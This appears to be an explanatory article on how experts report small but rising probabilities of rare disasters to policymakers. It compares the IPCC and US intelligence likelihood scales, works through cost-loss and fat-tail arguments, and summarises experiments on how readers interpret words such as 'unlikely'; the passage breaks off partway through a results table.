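# Communicating small but growing probabilities of rare, high-impact outcomes to policymakers

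## What a small but growing probability is, and the scales used to report it

Some disasters are unlikely today but become more likely as conditions change. An ice sheet may become more likely to collapse as the planet warms, and a mass-casualty attack may become easier to carry out as AI systems grow more capable. Experts who estimate these probabilities have to report them to ministers, legislators and officials, who must decide how to respond to an event that will probably not happen. Research on how to communicate such probabilities comes from climate science, intelligence analysis and the psychology of risk.

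The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. In the physical-science volume of its Sixth Assessment, *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021) states with "high confidence" that the "probability of low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes increases with higher global warming levels" (paragraph C.3.2). This is still the panel's current wording, since expert review of the successor volume's first draft was scheduled for August to October 2026 (IPCC, 2026).

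A full message about a growing probability includes the outcome, the driver (the quantity with which the probability rises), the time window for which the probability holds, the probability itself, and the level of confidence (a judgment of how good the evidence is). The outcome in C.3.2 is a class of events, including ice-sheet collapse and abrupt changes in ocean circulation. The driver is global warming, and confidence is high. C.3.2 gives no time window, so a reader cannot tell whether it concerns the next decade or the next three centuries. It also gives no starting level for the probability and no size for the increase, only that the probability rises.

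Allan and colleagues define low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes as those whose potential impacts could be high and whose probability is low "or not well known (as in the context of deep uncertainty)". Deep uncertainty means that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that would give them. The label therefore covers both an event with a well-supported chance of 1 in 1,000 and an event for which nobody has a defensible number. A reader who takes "low-likelihood" at face value will assume in both cases that somebody has measured the chance and found it small.

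The missing number is at least consistent with the IPCC's own rules. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells authors to fit the precision of a finding to what they know. Authors who know the sign of a change but little about its size should state their confidence and explain it, and C.3.2 makes a claim of this kind. Authors who have a range should attach a probability to it if they can, and those who have a full distribution should publish it, with numbers for the tails as far as possible.

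Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, a comment on an earlier IPCC summary, objects that a bare "high confidence" after a general statement seems to mean little more than "we think that". The objection also applies here and seems to have some force, since an official who reads C.3.2 learns that warming makes bad surprises more likely, which she probably assumed already.

She cannot tell from it whether another half degree of warming raises the chance from 1% to 2% or to 20%.

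Two paragraphs later, in C.3.4, Allan and colleagues left a different gap. They had medium confidence that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a large system of ocean currents, will not collapse abruptly before 2100. They gave an outcome, a time window and a confidence level, but no probability. They then wrote that a collapse, if it came, would "very likely" cause abrupt shifts in regional weather. This is a conditional forecast, the probability of one event if another happens first. A hurried reader can easily mistake it for the chance of a collapse.

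The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, gives an example of a complete message in *New report suggests more global temperature records ahead* (2026). Its forecasters put the chance that any single year from 2026 to 2030 will be more than 2°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average at less than 1%. They had high confidence in their temperature forecasts because the method does well on hindcasts, which are "forecasts" of years already past. They also named the driver: single years will cross such thresholds more often as the underlying temperature approaches them. A complete message is easier to give for yearly temperatures than for an ice sheet because forecasters can check their method every year.

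### Why a stated probability grows

A newly published probability may be higher than the last one because the driver of the risk has risen, because the evidence has changed, or because the new estimate uses a different time window or definition. Only a rise in the driver means that the danger itself has increased.

The chance of a year above 1.5°C of warming is a fairly clear example of a probability that grew because its underlying cause did. Forecasters put the chance of at least one such year in the next five at 40% in their 2020 report and 86% in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Global temperatures could break heat record in next five years* (2025). Before 2014 they had considered such a year implausible. The models also changed over that period, but the planet warmed and the forecast window stayed at five years.

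New evidence can change an estimate even when the thing being estimated has not changed. Allan and colleagues reported that better methods and new datasets had raised the estimate of global warming to date by about 0.1°C, and they said in a footnote that this was not additional physical warming. Anyone who reads the probability of an ice-sheet collapse from a curve plotted against temperature would get a slightly higher figure after that revision.

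The asteroid Bennu shows how a longer time window can raise a reported probability. OPB's *Higher but still slim odds of asteroid Bennu slamming Earth* (2021) reported that scientists had put the odds of an impact through 2200 at 1 in 2,700, and that after a spacecraft visit they put the odds through 2300 at 1 in 1,750. The second estimate used new data as well as covering an extra century. NASA also put the odds at 1 in 2,700 for a single day, 24 September 2182, so the chance through 2200 was at least as high as before. The added century may account for all of the increase or only part of it.

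If the yearly chance p of an event stays constant and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 1% yearly chance comes to 4.9% over five years and 63% over a century. If whatever drives the risk is increasing, p increases too, and a calculation from today's p understates the chance over the whole period.

How the event is defined matters just as much. In its 2026 update WMO gave a 91% chance that at least one year up to 2030 will exceed 1.5°C, and a 75% chance that the five-year average will. Neither figure is the chance of passing the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C level, which scientists typically assess over 20 years. If a newspaper reported 75% one week and 91% the next, readers could mistake the change in definition for a growing risk.

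*Analytic Standards* (ICD 203), a 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires US intelligence analysts to state whether a major judgment differs from earlier published ones and to make clear what new information or reasoning led to it.

### Ratios, words and confidence

An absolute probability is the chance that an outcome occurs, such as 1% a year. A risk ratio is the new probability divided by the old one, as in "ten times as likely". The ratio alone does not show the starting probability, so "ten times as likely" can describe a rise from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million or from 5% to 50%.

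The published probability that Bennu will hit Earth rose from 0.037% to 0.057%, which is a ratio of about 1.5 or an increase of 0.02 percentage points. Davide Farnocchia, who worked on the estimate, preferred the absolute view, saying "It's not a significant change", as quoted in Freethink's *NASA updates the odds on Bennu asteroid hitting Earth*. The two probabilities cover different time windows, so the ratio is not strictly a proper one. Coastal projections by Allan and colleagues are a better example. They expect that by 2100, extreme sea levels that used to occur once a century will occur at least once a year at more than half of all tide gauges, which is at least a hundredfold rise in frequency.

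A verbal probability is a word or phrase that stands for a probability. These phrases differ in directionality, meaning whether they point to the outcome happening or not happening. The Met Office's *Global climate predictions show temperatures expected to remain at or near record* uses both kinds in one sentence, where it describes a 2°C year as "exceptionally unlikely" and also as "a small possibility". Experiments discussed later test whether readers interpret the two phrases the same way.

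Confidence is separate from all of these. Mastrandrea and colleagues based it on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree. They set five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and warned that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". Medium confidence that the Atlantic circulation will survive to 2100 does not mean a 50% chance. Forecasters can also have high confidence in a very low probability, as WMO's did.

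The American rules on confidence grew out of the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which contained unexplained confidence language, according to the National Intelligence University. Congress responded in 2004 with a law on how analysts express uncertainty. ICD 203 now forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The IPCC does combine the two. For example, one sentence in its 2021 summary describes the share of major tropical cyclones as "likely" to have increased and ends with "medium confidence". *Confident, likely, or both* notes critics' complaints that the distinctions between the IPCC's scales remain unclear.

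### The two scales

A likelihood scale is an official table that matches verbal probabilities to numerical ranges. The table below compares the IPCC's scale with the US scale in ICD 203. For each probability range, it lists the narrowest IPCC term that fits and the corresponding terms from ICD 203's two interchangeable sets.

| Probability | IPCC | US intelligence (ICD 203) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | exceptionally unlikely (0–1%) | no term |
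| 1–5% | extremely unlikely (0–5%)* | almost no chance; remote (1–5%) |
| 5–10% | very unlikely (0–10%) | very unlikely; highly improbable (5–20%) |
| 10–20% | unlikely (0–33%) | very unlikely; highly improbable (5–20%) |
| 20–33% | unlikely (0–33%) | unlikely; improbable (20–45%) |
| 33–45% | about as likely as not (33–66%) | unlikely; improbable (20–45%) |
| 45–55% | about as likely as not (33–66%) | roughly even chance; roughly even odds (45–55%) |
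| 55–66% | about as likely as not (33–66%) | likely; probable (55–80%) |
| 66–80% | likely (66–100%) | likely; probable (55–80%) |
| 80–90% | likely (66–100%) | very likely; highly probable (80–95%) |
| 90–95% | very likely (90–100%) | very likely; highly probable (80–95%) |
| 95–99% | extremely likely (95–100%)* | almost certain; nearly certain (95–99%) |
| Above 99% | virtually certain (99–100%) | no term |

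*Additional IPCC terms, for use when appropriate. Another, "more likely than not", covers everything above 50%.

The IPCC's ranges are nested, so calling a 0.5% chance "unlikely" is vague but not wrong. Each American range starts where the previous one ends. The two scales also define the same words differently, so a 15% chance is "unlikely" for the IPCC and "very unlikely" for a US analyst.

Both scales have few terms for very small probabilities. The IPCC scale has two terms for probabilities below 5%, one of them an additional term, and only one for those below 1%. ICD 203 has one term below 5% and none below 1%. If a probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200, it becomes fifty times as large, but an IPCC author who keeps to the scale will call it "exceptionally unlikely" both times, and an analyst following ICD 203 has no permitted term for either value.

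In 2025 Adam Scaife of the Met Office put the chance of a 2°C year within five years at about 1% and said that it had been "effectively impossible just a few years ago", The Independent reported. He called it "exceptionally unlikely", a label that doesn't show the increase because it would have been just as correct for the earlier, negligible chance. To avoid this, authors can follow the IPCC guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues, who preferred a numerical range or a full distribution to verbal terms whenever there is enough information.

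The UK government's national risk assessment uses a scale built for rare events. Departments estimate the percentage chance of a reasonable worst case and score it from 1 to 5, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. The estimate covers five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts. The top score begins at 25% because all the risks are relatively unlikely, as The National's *New government register lists most serious threats posed to the UK* (2023) explained. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a future pandemic a likelihood of 5–25%, which earns a 4 and the label "High". The three lower scores cover chances below 5%. An 8% chance is therefore "High" on this scale but "very unlikely" on both of the others.

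### Who the policymakers are and what they receive

Policymakers have quite different jobs, and few of them read the underlying research. Ministers decide whether to spend money on a risk or on something else, and legislators write the rules and approve the funding. Negotiators bargain with other governments over shared targets. Emergency managers decide whether to stock supplies or evacuate a town, sometimes within hours.

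Climate negotiators and ministries get the IPCC's summaries. The rules for its Synthesis Report, which combines the separate volumes, call for a non-technical style, and government delegates approve the summary line by line (IPCC, 2025). The rules also set a length of 5 to 10 pages, but the last such summary ran to 31, including more than eight pages of figures.

Intelligence agencies write for readers ICD 203 calls "customers", in products ranging from formal assessments to daily crisis reports. Analysts must state the main message first. When an improbable event could have a high impact, they must also take particular care to set out the alternatives, and should identify signs that would make one of them more or less likely.

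Emergency managers work from alerts and from planning documents such as the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). The register is the public version of an internal security assessment, and the government wrote it for people who work on risk and resilience, including those in businesses and voluntary organisations.

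## Why a small change in a small probability can matter to a decision

An official given an estimate of a small probability often has to decide whether to pay for protection. Meteorologists describe this choice with a simple cost-loss model. Protection costs an amount C whether or not the event happens. Without protection, the official loses an amount L if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, lists these outcomes in a table of expenses, and the decision rule follows from it.

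If the event has probability p and would cause a loss L without protection, going without protection costs pL on average. Protection costs C, so it is cheaper when pL is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/L.

Suppose a government can protect a region for $200 million a year against an event that would cost $50 billion. The threshold C/L is 0.4%. If the yearly chance of the event is 0.3%, the expected loss is $150 million a year and the government should not pay for protection. If the chance is 0.6%, the expected loss is $300 million a year and it should. A rise of only 0.3 percentage points reverses the right decision. Both values are "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, so an official who hears only that phrase cannot tell which decision is right.

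This government's decision changes only if the probability crosses its threshold, so a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% would not change it, and neither would a doubling from 5% to 10%. The scientists who estimate the probability usually don't know each reader's threshold. CAWCR notes that forecasts have the most value for a user whose ratio of cost to loss equals the event's usual frequency. A business with a threshold of 20% can ignore a dispute over whether the probability is 0.3% or 0.6%, but this government can't.

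Richardson uses this model in *Predictability and Economic Value* to show how probability forecasts can support yes-or-no decisions, but acknowledges that it is a simplification. The version above assumes that protection prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the threshold doubles to 0.8% and the government should not pay at either probability. The model also treats a loss of $50 billion as 250 times as bad as a loss of $200 million. A country that would struggle to recover from the larger loss has reason to act even when the probability is below 0.4%. The official in the model also decides only once, whereas real officials can often wait for better information. Waiting makes sense if they can put the protection in place quickly, but it makes much less sense if the protection takes ten years to build.

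### Why tails grow faster than averages

A fairly modest change in average conditions can push the probability of an extreme event across a threshold. Suppose a city's hottest temperature each year follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and its power grid fails when the temperature reaches 3 standard deviations above the average. (A standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average.) The chance of failure in any year is 0.13%, the figure Conte and Kelly (2021) give for this part of a normal distribution. If the average then rises by one standard deviation, the grid fails at only 2 standard deviations above the new average, and the yearly chance of failure rises to 2.3%, about 17 times as high.

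The multiplier is so large because the bell curve falls more and more steeply as it moves away from the centre. At a distance of x standard deviations its height is proportional to e^(−x²/2). Shifting the curve upwards by one standard deviation multiplies the height at x by e^(x − ½), which is about 1.6 at one standard deviation, 12 at three and 33 at four. The rarer the event was at the start, the more its probability grows in relative terms:

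| Danger point above the old average | Chance before the shift | Chance after a shift of one standard deviation | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 50% | 3 |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 2.3% | 17 |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.003% | 0.13% | 43 |

If a grid failure would cost $50 billion and protection costs $200 million a year, the average needs to rise by only about 0.35 standard deviations before protection is worth buying. An official who watches the average might not be alarmed by a change that small.

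These multipliers apply only to the normal distribution, and a different tail can give much smaller ones. If the chance of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x³, moving the danger point from 3 units to 2 multiplies the chance by about 3.4, and moving it from 4 units to 3 multiplies it by only 2.4. Extremes are already more common under such a distribution, so the same shift increases their probability by a smaller factor. A scientist who reports a risk ratio for a rare event should therefore say which distribution they assumed, since past data rarely include enough extremes to show which one is right.

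### How a rising yearly risk adds up

If the yearly risk changes, the earlier formula for accumulated risk becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), with a separate p for each year. If the risk rises in equal steps from 0.1% in the first year to 1% in the tenth, the chance over the decade is 5.4%, compared with 1.0% if it stays at 0.1%. Almost half of the 5.4% comes from the last three years.

Suppose a government can buy the same $200 million protection one year at a time. The risk in the first year is a quarter of the threshold, so the government should wait until the risk passes 0.4%, in year five. If it has to decide now for the whole decade, protection would cost $2 billion, while the expected loss without it is about $2.7 billion, ignoring any discount for later years. The government should therefore commit today, even though today's risk alone would not justify it. If the risk stayed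 at 0.1%, the expected loss over the decade would be only about $0.5 billion.

An adviser who reports "0.1% a year" without saying how that probability is expected to change therefore leaves out the fact the long-term decision depends on. Readers are unlikely to fill it in themselves, because people tend to misjudge both accumulated and rising risks, as experiments covered later show.

### Why a good forecast has no predictable trend

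The yearly risk in this example rises on a known schedule, but a forecast of one fixed event, such as "at least one disaster by the end of year ten", should not.

Suppose a forecaster gives such an event a 2% chance and expects to give it 4% next year. She already has a reason to think 2% is too low, so she should say 4% now. In general, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold next year, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. The forecast will still change as news arrives, but nobody should be able to predict from what she already knows whether it will rise or fall on average.

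Upward and downward revisions to a forecast can differ in size and likelihood. A 2% forecast is consistent with a 90% chance of falling to 1% and a 10% chance of jumping to 11%, because 0.9 × 1% plus 0.1 × 11% is 2%. This pattern is common with rare disasters, where the forecast falls slightly in most years and rises sharply in a few.

This can produce two correct series of probabilities that move in opposite directions. At the start of the ten-year example, the chance of a disaster by the end of year ten is 5.4%. After five years without one, it has fallen to 3.9% because half the window has passed safely, while the risk for the coming year has risen from 0.1% to 0.6%. A minister who sees only the falling series may conclude that the danger is passing, when the coming year is six times as dangerous as the first. The fall doesn't break the rule against predictable trends, because the forecast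 would have gone to 100% if a disaster had happened.

A forecast with a moving window can also rise predictably. "Within the next five years" covers different years in each WMO update, so the forecast chance of a year above 1.5°C could keep rising as the planet warmed, without any error by the forecasters. If every update had covered the same years, a long run of upward revisions would suggest that the forecasters had been too slow to account for warming or had been unlucky.

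For a fixed event, the forecast should already include the driver's expected growth. An increase is news only if the driver has grown faster than forecasters expected, or if they have learned something about its effects.

### Fat tails and Weitzman's argument

The calculations so far assume that analysts know the size of the loss and can estimate its probability. For an unprecedented catastrophe, both assumptions may be false. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this ignorance gives the worst outcomes more weight in a decision.

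The probability of an extreme outcome shrinks at least exponentially with its size in a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly in a fat-tailed one. Weitzman supposed that the growth of consumption follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation economists don't know and have to estimate from a limited number of observations. Once they allow for all the values the standard deviation might have, the resulting distribution is a Student-t, which looks almost the same as the normal in the middle but has fat tails. More data help, but no finite set of data includes enough extreme disasters to rule out the fat tail.

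He then used a standard utility function, in which an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as consumption approaches zero. As disasters get bigger, their probability falls as a power of their size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption to the survivors grows exponentially. The value eventually grows faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite.

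Weitzman kept the expected value finite by setting a minimum level of consumption. That minimum depends on how much a society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. His "dismal theorem" is that the expected value grows without limit as this willingness to pay grows. In one example, he valued survival at 1,000 times current consumption and assumed a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that would end life. On those assumptions, society should give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid that chance. If survival is worth only 100 times consumption, roughly the ratio he took from studies of individual lives, the same formula gives 33%.

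For climate change, he combined 22 published studies and allowed for carbon that warming might release from permafrost and other natural stores. He estimated a 5% chance of warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C, over about two centuries. He called these figures "wildly uncertain", and the IPCC has since narrowed its estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. He used the figures to show that an analyst who leaves out such extreme outcomes is making a large choice without defending it. He objected to the view that "when probabilities are small and imprecise, then they should be set precisely to 0".

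Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected first to Weitzman's utility function. Suppose $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that might kill everyone. Under Weitzman's assumptions, society should pay even if the chance of impact is 10⁻²⁰ or far smaller. No real society behaves like this, and it is hard to see why one should. Nordhaus proposed treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, so that society would not have to spend a fortune on every imaginable disaster.

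He also showed that a fat tail produces the infinite result only if it is fat enough relative to people's aversion to risk. The tails in two databases of past collapses in consumption did not seem fat enough, and he thought evidence from ancient climates put a secure, if fairly high, upper limit on warming. The theorem also does not consider policies. If no available policy could prevent the worst asteroid strikes, those strikes should not affect the choice between policies, however terrible the strikes would be.

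In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) used a rule on how far from a fault people may build to show how much rare events can matter to a decision. Planners might start with the earthquake that comes once in a hundred years and then consider rarer ones. In many cases, the safe distance soon settles. In others, the rarer earthquakes change it considerably before it settles, which he called weak tail dominance. Under the dismal theorem, it never settles, and each rarer earthquake calls for a greater distance. Nordhaus found no proven case of this last kind and concluded that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

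Weitzman had anticipated part of the criticism. He argued that limiting the loss removes the infinity but makes the answer depend heavily on a limit that nobody knows how to set. The gap between 83% and 33% in the example above supports this. He also recognised that his principle could "freeze all progress if taken too literally", and that remedies such as nuclear power or geoengineering might have fat tails of their own.

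The objection that speculative probabilities would dictate policy is harder to answer. Weitzman responded by asking how tightly evidence constrains the estimate of each risk. Astronomers know enough about asteroid orbits and past collisions to show that the chance of a giant impact is very small. He estimated that a climate cataclysm was roughly 10,000 times as likely over two centuries, although his own inputs give a ratio nearer 5,000. He also listed pandemics, biotechnology and "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes, but ranked them below climate change on what he admitted was perhaps "little more than raw intuition", which is a weak basis for a budget. A poorly understood risk deserves study and perhaps some insurance, but ignorance alone can't determine how much to spend, because it could justify almost any figure.

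The practical case for paying attention to tails holds even without the infinite result. In *The importance of ‘extremely unlikely’ events*, Quiggin assumed no fat tails and left out outcomes with a probability of 1% or less. He looked at the top tenth of estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes. Suppose that sensitivity there is twice the median, that damage grows with the square of warming, and that a dollar is worth twice as much to the poorer people in that future. Each outcome in the top tenth then counts eight times as much as the median outcome. If the other nine-tenths count the same as the median on average, the top tenth contributes 0.8 of a total of 1.7, or nearly half of the expected harm.

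Quiggin also pointed out that the yearly risk of death in rich countries is around 1%, and that nobody would think it sensible to ignore that risk when deciding whether to smoke. An official who treats "very unlikely" as "safe to disregard" would be ignoring a large part of the expected cost of climate change. The climate scientist Rowan Sutton calls for risk-based reporting for similar reasons, which is covered in a later section.

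### What coarse categories cost

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as encouragement. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) opens with this episode and then measures how much information forecasters lose when they replace numbers with broad categories.

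The researchers used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The volunteers gave numerical probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a certain date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a category and compared the accuracy of the original and rounded forecasts. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so a higher score means a worse forecast. The table gives the average increase in error for all forecasters and for the "superforecasters", the top 2% of performers each year.

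| Categories used for rounding | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven ranges of ICD 203 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three ranges, like confidence levels | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two ranges, like "we judge that" | 31.4% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters started with very small errors, which makes their percentage increases look more dramatic, but the best forecasters still clearly lost the most. Anyone designing a likelihood scale can learn from the difference between the two seven-range systems. Equal ranges group everything below about 14% together, while ICD 203 has a separate range for chances up to 5%. That narrower range preserved much of the superforecasters' advantage.

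The contrast between forecasters is clearest at low probabilities. When the researchers rounded forecasts in the lowest of the seven equal ranges, superforecasters' errors rose by 86% on average. Errors for all forecasters rose by 3.4%, and on the median question rounding slightly improved the full group's accuracy. Friedman said that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, in comments the US Holocaust Memorial Museum published on a paper led by his co-author Barbara Mellers. That seems right for skilled forecasters, but a finely graded low number from an ordinary forecaster may contain little more information than a category.

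The study can't show that anyone can distinguish 0.3% from 0.6% by judgment. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 equal probability categories, each about nine percentage points wide. Forecasters also made their predictions an average of only 76 days before a question closed. Claims of finer precision over several years need other support, such as long records of similar events or a model that forecasters have tested.

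The Brier score is also a poor measure of what such a distinction is worth. A forecaster who says 0.5% when the true chance is 0.3% adds only 0.000004 to her expected score. In the $50 billion example, the same error leads the government to buy protection that costs $50 million a year more than it saves. Rounding to ICD 203's lowest range does more damage, because its midpoint of 3% implies an expected loss of $1.5 billion a year. A government that relied on that midpoint would buy the protection whether the true chance was 0.6%, 0.3% or 0.01%.

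## Experiments on the words for low probabilities

Rounding a forecast to a broad category loses information even if every reader knows what the category means, and many readers of official reports don't. They can take a phrase such as "very unlikely" to mean a probability far from the official one, and they may draw different conclusions from two phrases that they think mean the same probability.

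### How far readers depart from the official scales

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues have tested the IPCC's probability terms on the public several times, starting with sentences from its 2007 report. Their participants came first from a single university, then from a national sample of Americans, and then from 24 countries, where the researchers used 17 languages. Each time, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The magazine reported that the public's average estimate for "very unlikely" was 41%, while the official definition is a chance of at most 10%.

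This makes different terms sound alike. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants in one of these studies put "unlikely" at 44% on average and "likely" at 54%. If scientists changed their description of an event from "unlikely" to "likely", these readers would see a rise of about 10 percentage points. On the IPCC's scale, a gap of 33 points separates the two ranges.

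Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma of the news site SciDev.Net that cautious readings could dilute the IPCC's message, because readers would underestimate some of the dangers. This worry is reasonable for "very likely", but the same habit makes readers overestimate low probabilities.

Later studies found smaller errors for "unlikely" but still large ones for the phrases describing the lowest probabilities. For *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (2020), Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota showed 196 Americans and 198 British psychology students sentences adapted from IPCC reports, with a button that opened the official definitions. For "unlikely", 82% of the American estimates and 67% of the British ones fell within the official range of 0–33%. For "exceptionally unlikely", only 59% and 31% fell within 0–1%.

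Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, asked 149 people in the UK to translate the same phrases into percentages. The median answer was 25% for "unlikely" and 5% for "exceptionally unlikely". The mean for "exceptionally unlikely" was 10.3% because some participants gave very high numbers, up to 95%. Nobody can answer below zero, so large errors for such phrases can only be overestimates. A reader who takes a 0.5% chance for 5% overestimates the expected loss tenfold.

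### Numbers beside the words

Official reports usually define their probability terms in a table, which most readers ignore. Participants in one of Budescu's online surveys opened the table only about one time in eight, according to Wintle and colleagues, who looked for a better place to put the numerical definitions.

The researchers recruited 924 volunteers and showed them eight sentences from US intelligence reports. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", defined by the ranges in ICD 203. One group saw only the words. A second group could open the official table through a link, a third could hover over the phrase to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the phrase. For each sentence, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability the writer might mean.

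The researchers then measured how much each participant's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a participant takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points and together span 19, so the overlap is 53%. The table gives the average overlap and the share of best estimates that fell inside the official range.

| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates in the official range |
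|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the hovering text had little effect because about half the participants given them never used them. Among those who did, the average overlap was 44% with the link and 49% with the hovering text, both well below the result for brackets. "Unlikely" gave the worst results of the four phrases. Estimates also varied more for the two negative phrases than for the two positive ones, with standard deviations of about 21 and 13 points respectively.

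Brackets also helped readers of the IPCC's terms, though from a lower base. Wintle and colleagues report that in Budescu's comparison of the two formats, the overlap rose from 18.5% with a link to 33.6% with brackets. Part of the gap between the studies exists because they were scored differently. The IPCC's nested ranges may also confuse people, who can't easily tell whether "likely" stops where "very likely" begins. Fordham University, where Budescu works, said that in the international study the combined format helped most with the most extreme terms, where it doubled the rate of correct readings.

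Adding the official range in brackets doesn't show every increase. If a probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, for example, both values would be reported as "exceptionally unlikely (0–1%)". Budescu (2016) proposed to the IPCC that authors be free to narrow the range when their data allow it, as in "likely (65%–75%)" where the default range is 60–85%. An author could then write "exceptionally unlikely (0.5–0.7%)", and a reader could see the increase.

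People who interpret a probability correctly may still not make a sensible decision. Bodenberger and Thommes tested this with lottery tickets that paid 200 pence or nothing. They described the chance of winning in the IPCC's words to 149 participants and in numbers to 51, and asked each for the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. People given words would accept about 14 pence less than people given numbers when the chance was 50%, and about 23 pence less when it was 75%, even when the researchers compared only those who had translated the words roughly as intended. The researchers attribute this to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds.

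At the two lowest probabilities, 1% and 25%, they found no significant difference between words and numbers. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning is worth 2 pence on average, but participants wanted about 75 pence for it whether they had read "1%" or "exceptionally unlikely". The numerical group was small, and people may treat a small chance of a prize differently from a small chance of a disaster. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a number alone is enough to make people value a 1% chance sensibly.

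### "Unlikely" and "a small possibility"

The Norwegian psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen named directionality in a 1987 conference talk and later devised a test for it with Wibecke Brun. He describes the test in a lecture to European decision researchers (Teigen, 2025, *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*). People complete a sentence such as "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because…". If they give reasons why prices would rise, the phrase is positive. When "possible" is replaced with "not quite certain", they tend to give reasons why prices would not rise, so that phrase is negative, although most people think it implies a higher probability than "possible".

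The IPCC's terms for low probabilities are nearly all negative. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight preregistered experiments, with 4,150 participants, on how this affects readers.

In experiment 1, 301 UK residents each did four tasks. They translated a phrase into a number. They completed a sentence about a flood by choosing one of two reasons, that the area is close to the river or that it is far from it. They judged whether a climate scientist who used the phrase in a televised discussion agreed with the other scientists. Finally, they used a graph of sea-level projections to pick a rise that fit the phrase. Experiment 2 repeated the tasks with 481 people, two phrases and a simpler chart that showed 200 model runs, with rises of between 50 and 90 centimetres.

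| Phrase | Average probability | Chose a reason against | Thought the scientist disagreed | Picked a value outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | | |
| Unlikely | 19% | 91% | 53% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 35% | 40% |
| There is a small probability | 15% | 43% | 26% | 21% |
| There is a small possibility | 15% | 21% | 22% | 23% |
| **Experiment 2** | | | | |
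| Unlikely | 24% | 97% | 48% | 60% |
| There is a small possibility | 19% | 20% | 22% | 11% |

The phrases differ far more in the last three columns than in the first. In experiment 2, participants gave "unlikely" a slightly higher probability than "a small possibility", so a lower perceived probability can't explain why "unlikely" made them look for reasons against the outcome.

"The likelihood is low" behaves like a negative phrase although it contains no negation. Low-likelihood wording appears 115 times in the IPCC's 2021 report, more often than "unlikely", and it also appears in the term "low-likelihood, high-impact outcome". The researchers did not test that term, but it may well draw attention to the chance that nothing will happen. "A small probability" is also less clearly positive than "a small possibility", since 43% of participants completed it with a reason why the flood would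 not happen.

In the next two experiments, participants estimated how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with a forecast. In experiment 3, 414 people read newspaper headlines about warming in Australia and falling rainfall in Africa. They expected more scientists to agree when the headline used "a small possibility" than when it used "unlikely". The difference was large for warming (1.17 standard deviations) and small for rainfall (0.21). Participants also thought the warming forecast had better evidence behind it when it used "a small possibility", but the difference for rainfall was not significant.

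Authors can also avoid "unlikely" by calling the opposite outcome "likely". IPCC authors seem to prefer this, since they used "likely" 26 times as often as "unlikely" in the Sixth Assessment. In experiment 4, people expected more agreement with "likely to be less than 2°C" than with "unlikely to be more than 2°C". But this wording hides the dangerous outcome, and it failed in experiment 5, where the "likely" sentence contained a "not". In that experiment, 802 people each read one of four statements that the researchers attributed to the IPCC.

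| Statement about 3°C of warming | Scientists expected to agree, out of 100 | Thought it drew attention to warming reaching 3°C | Concern, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
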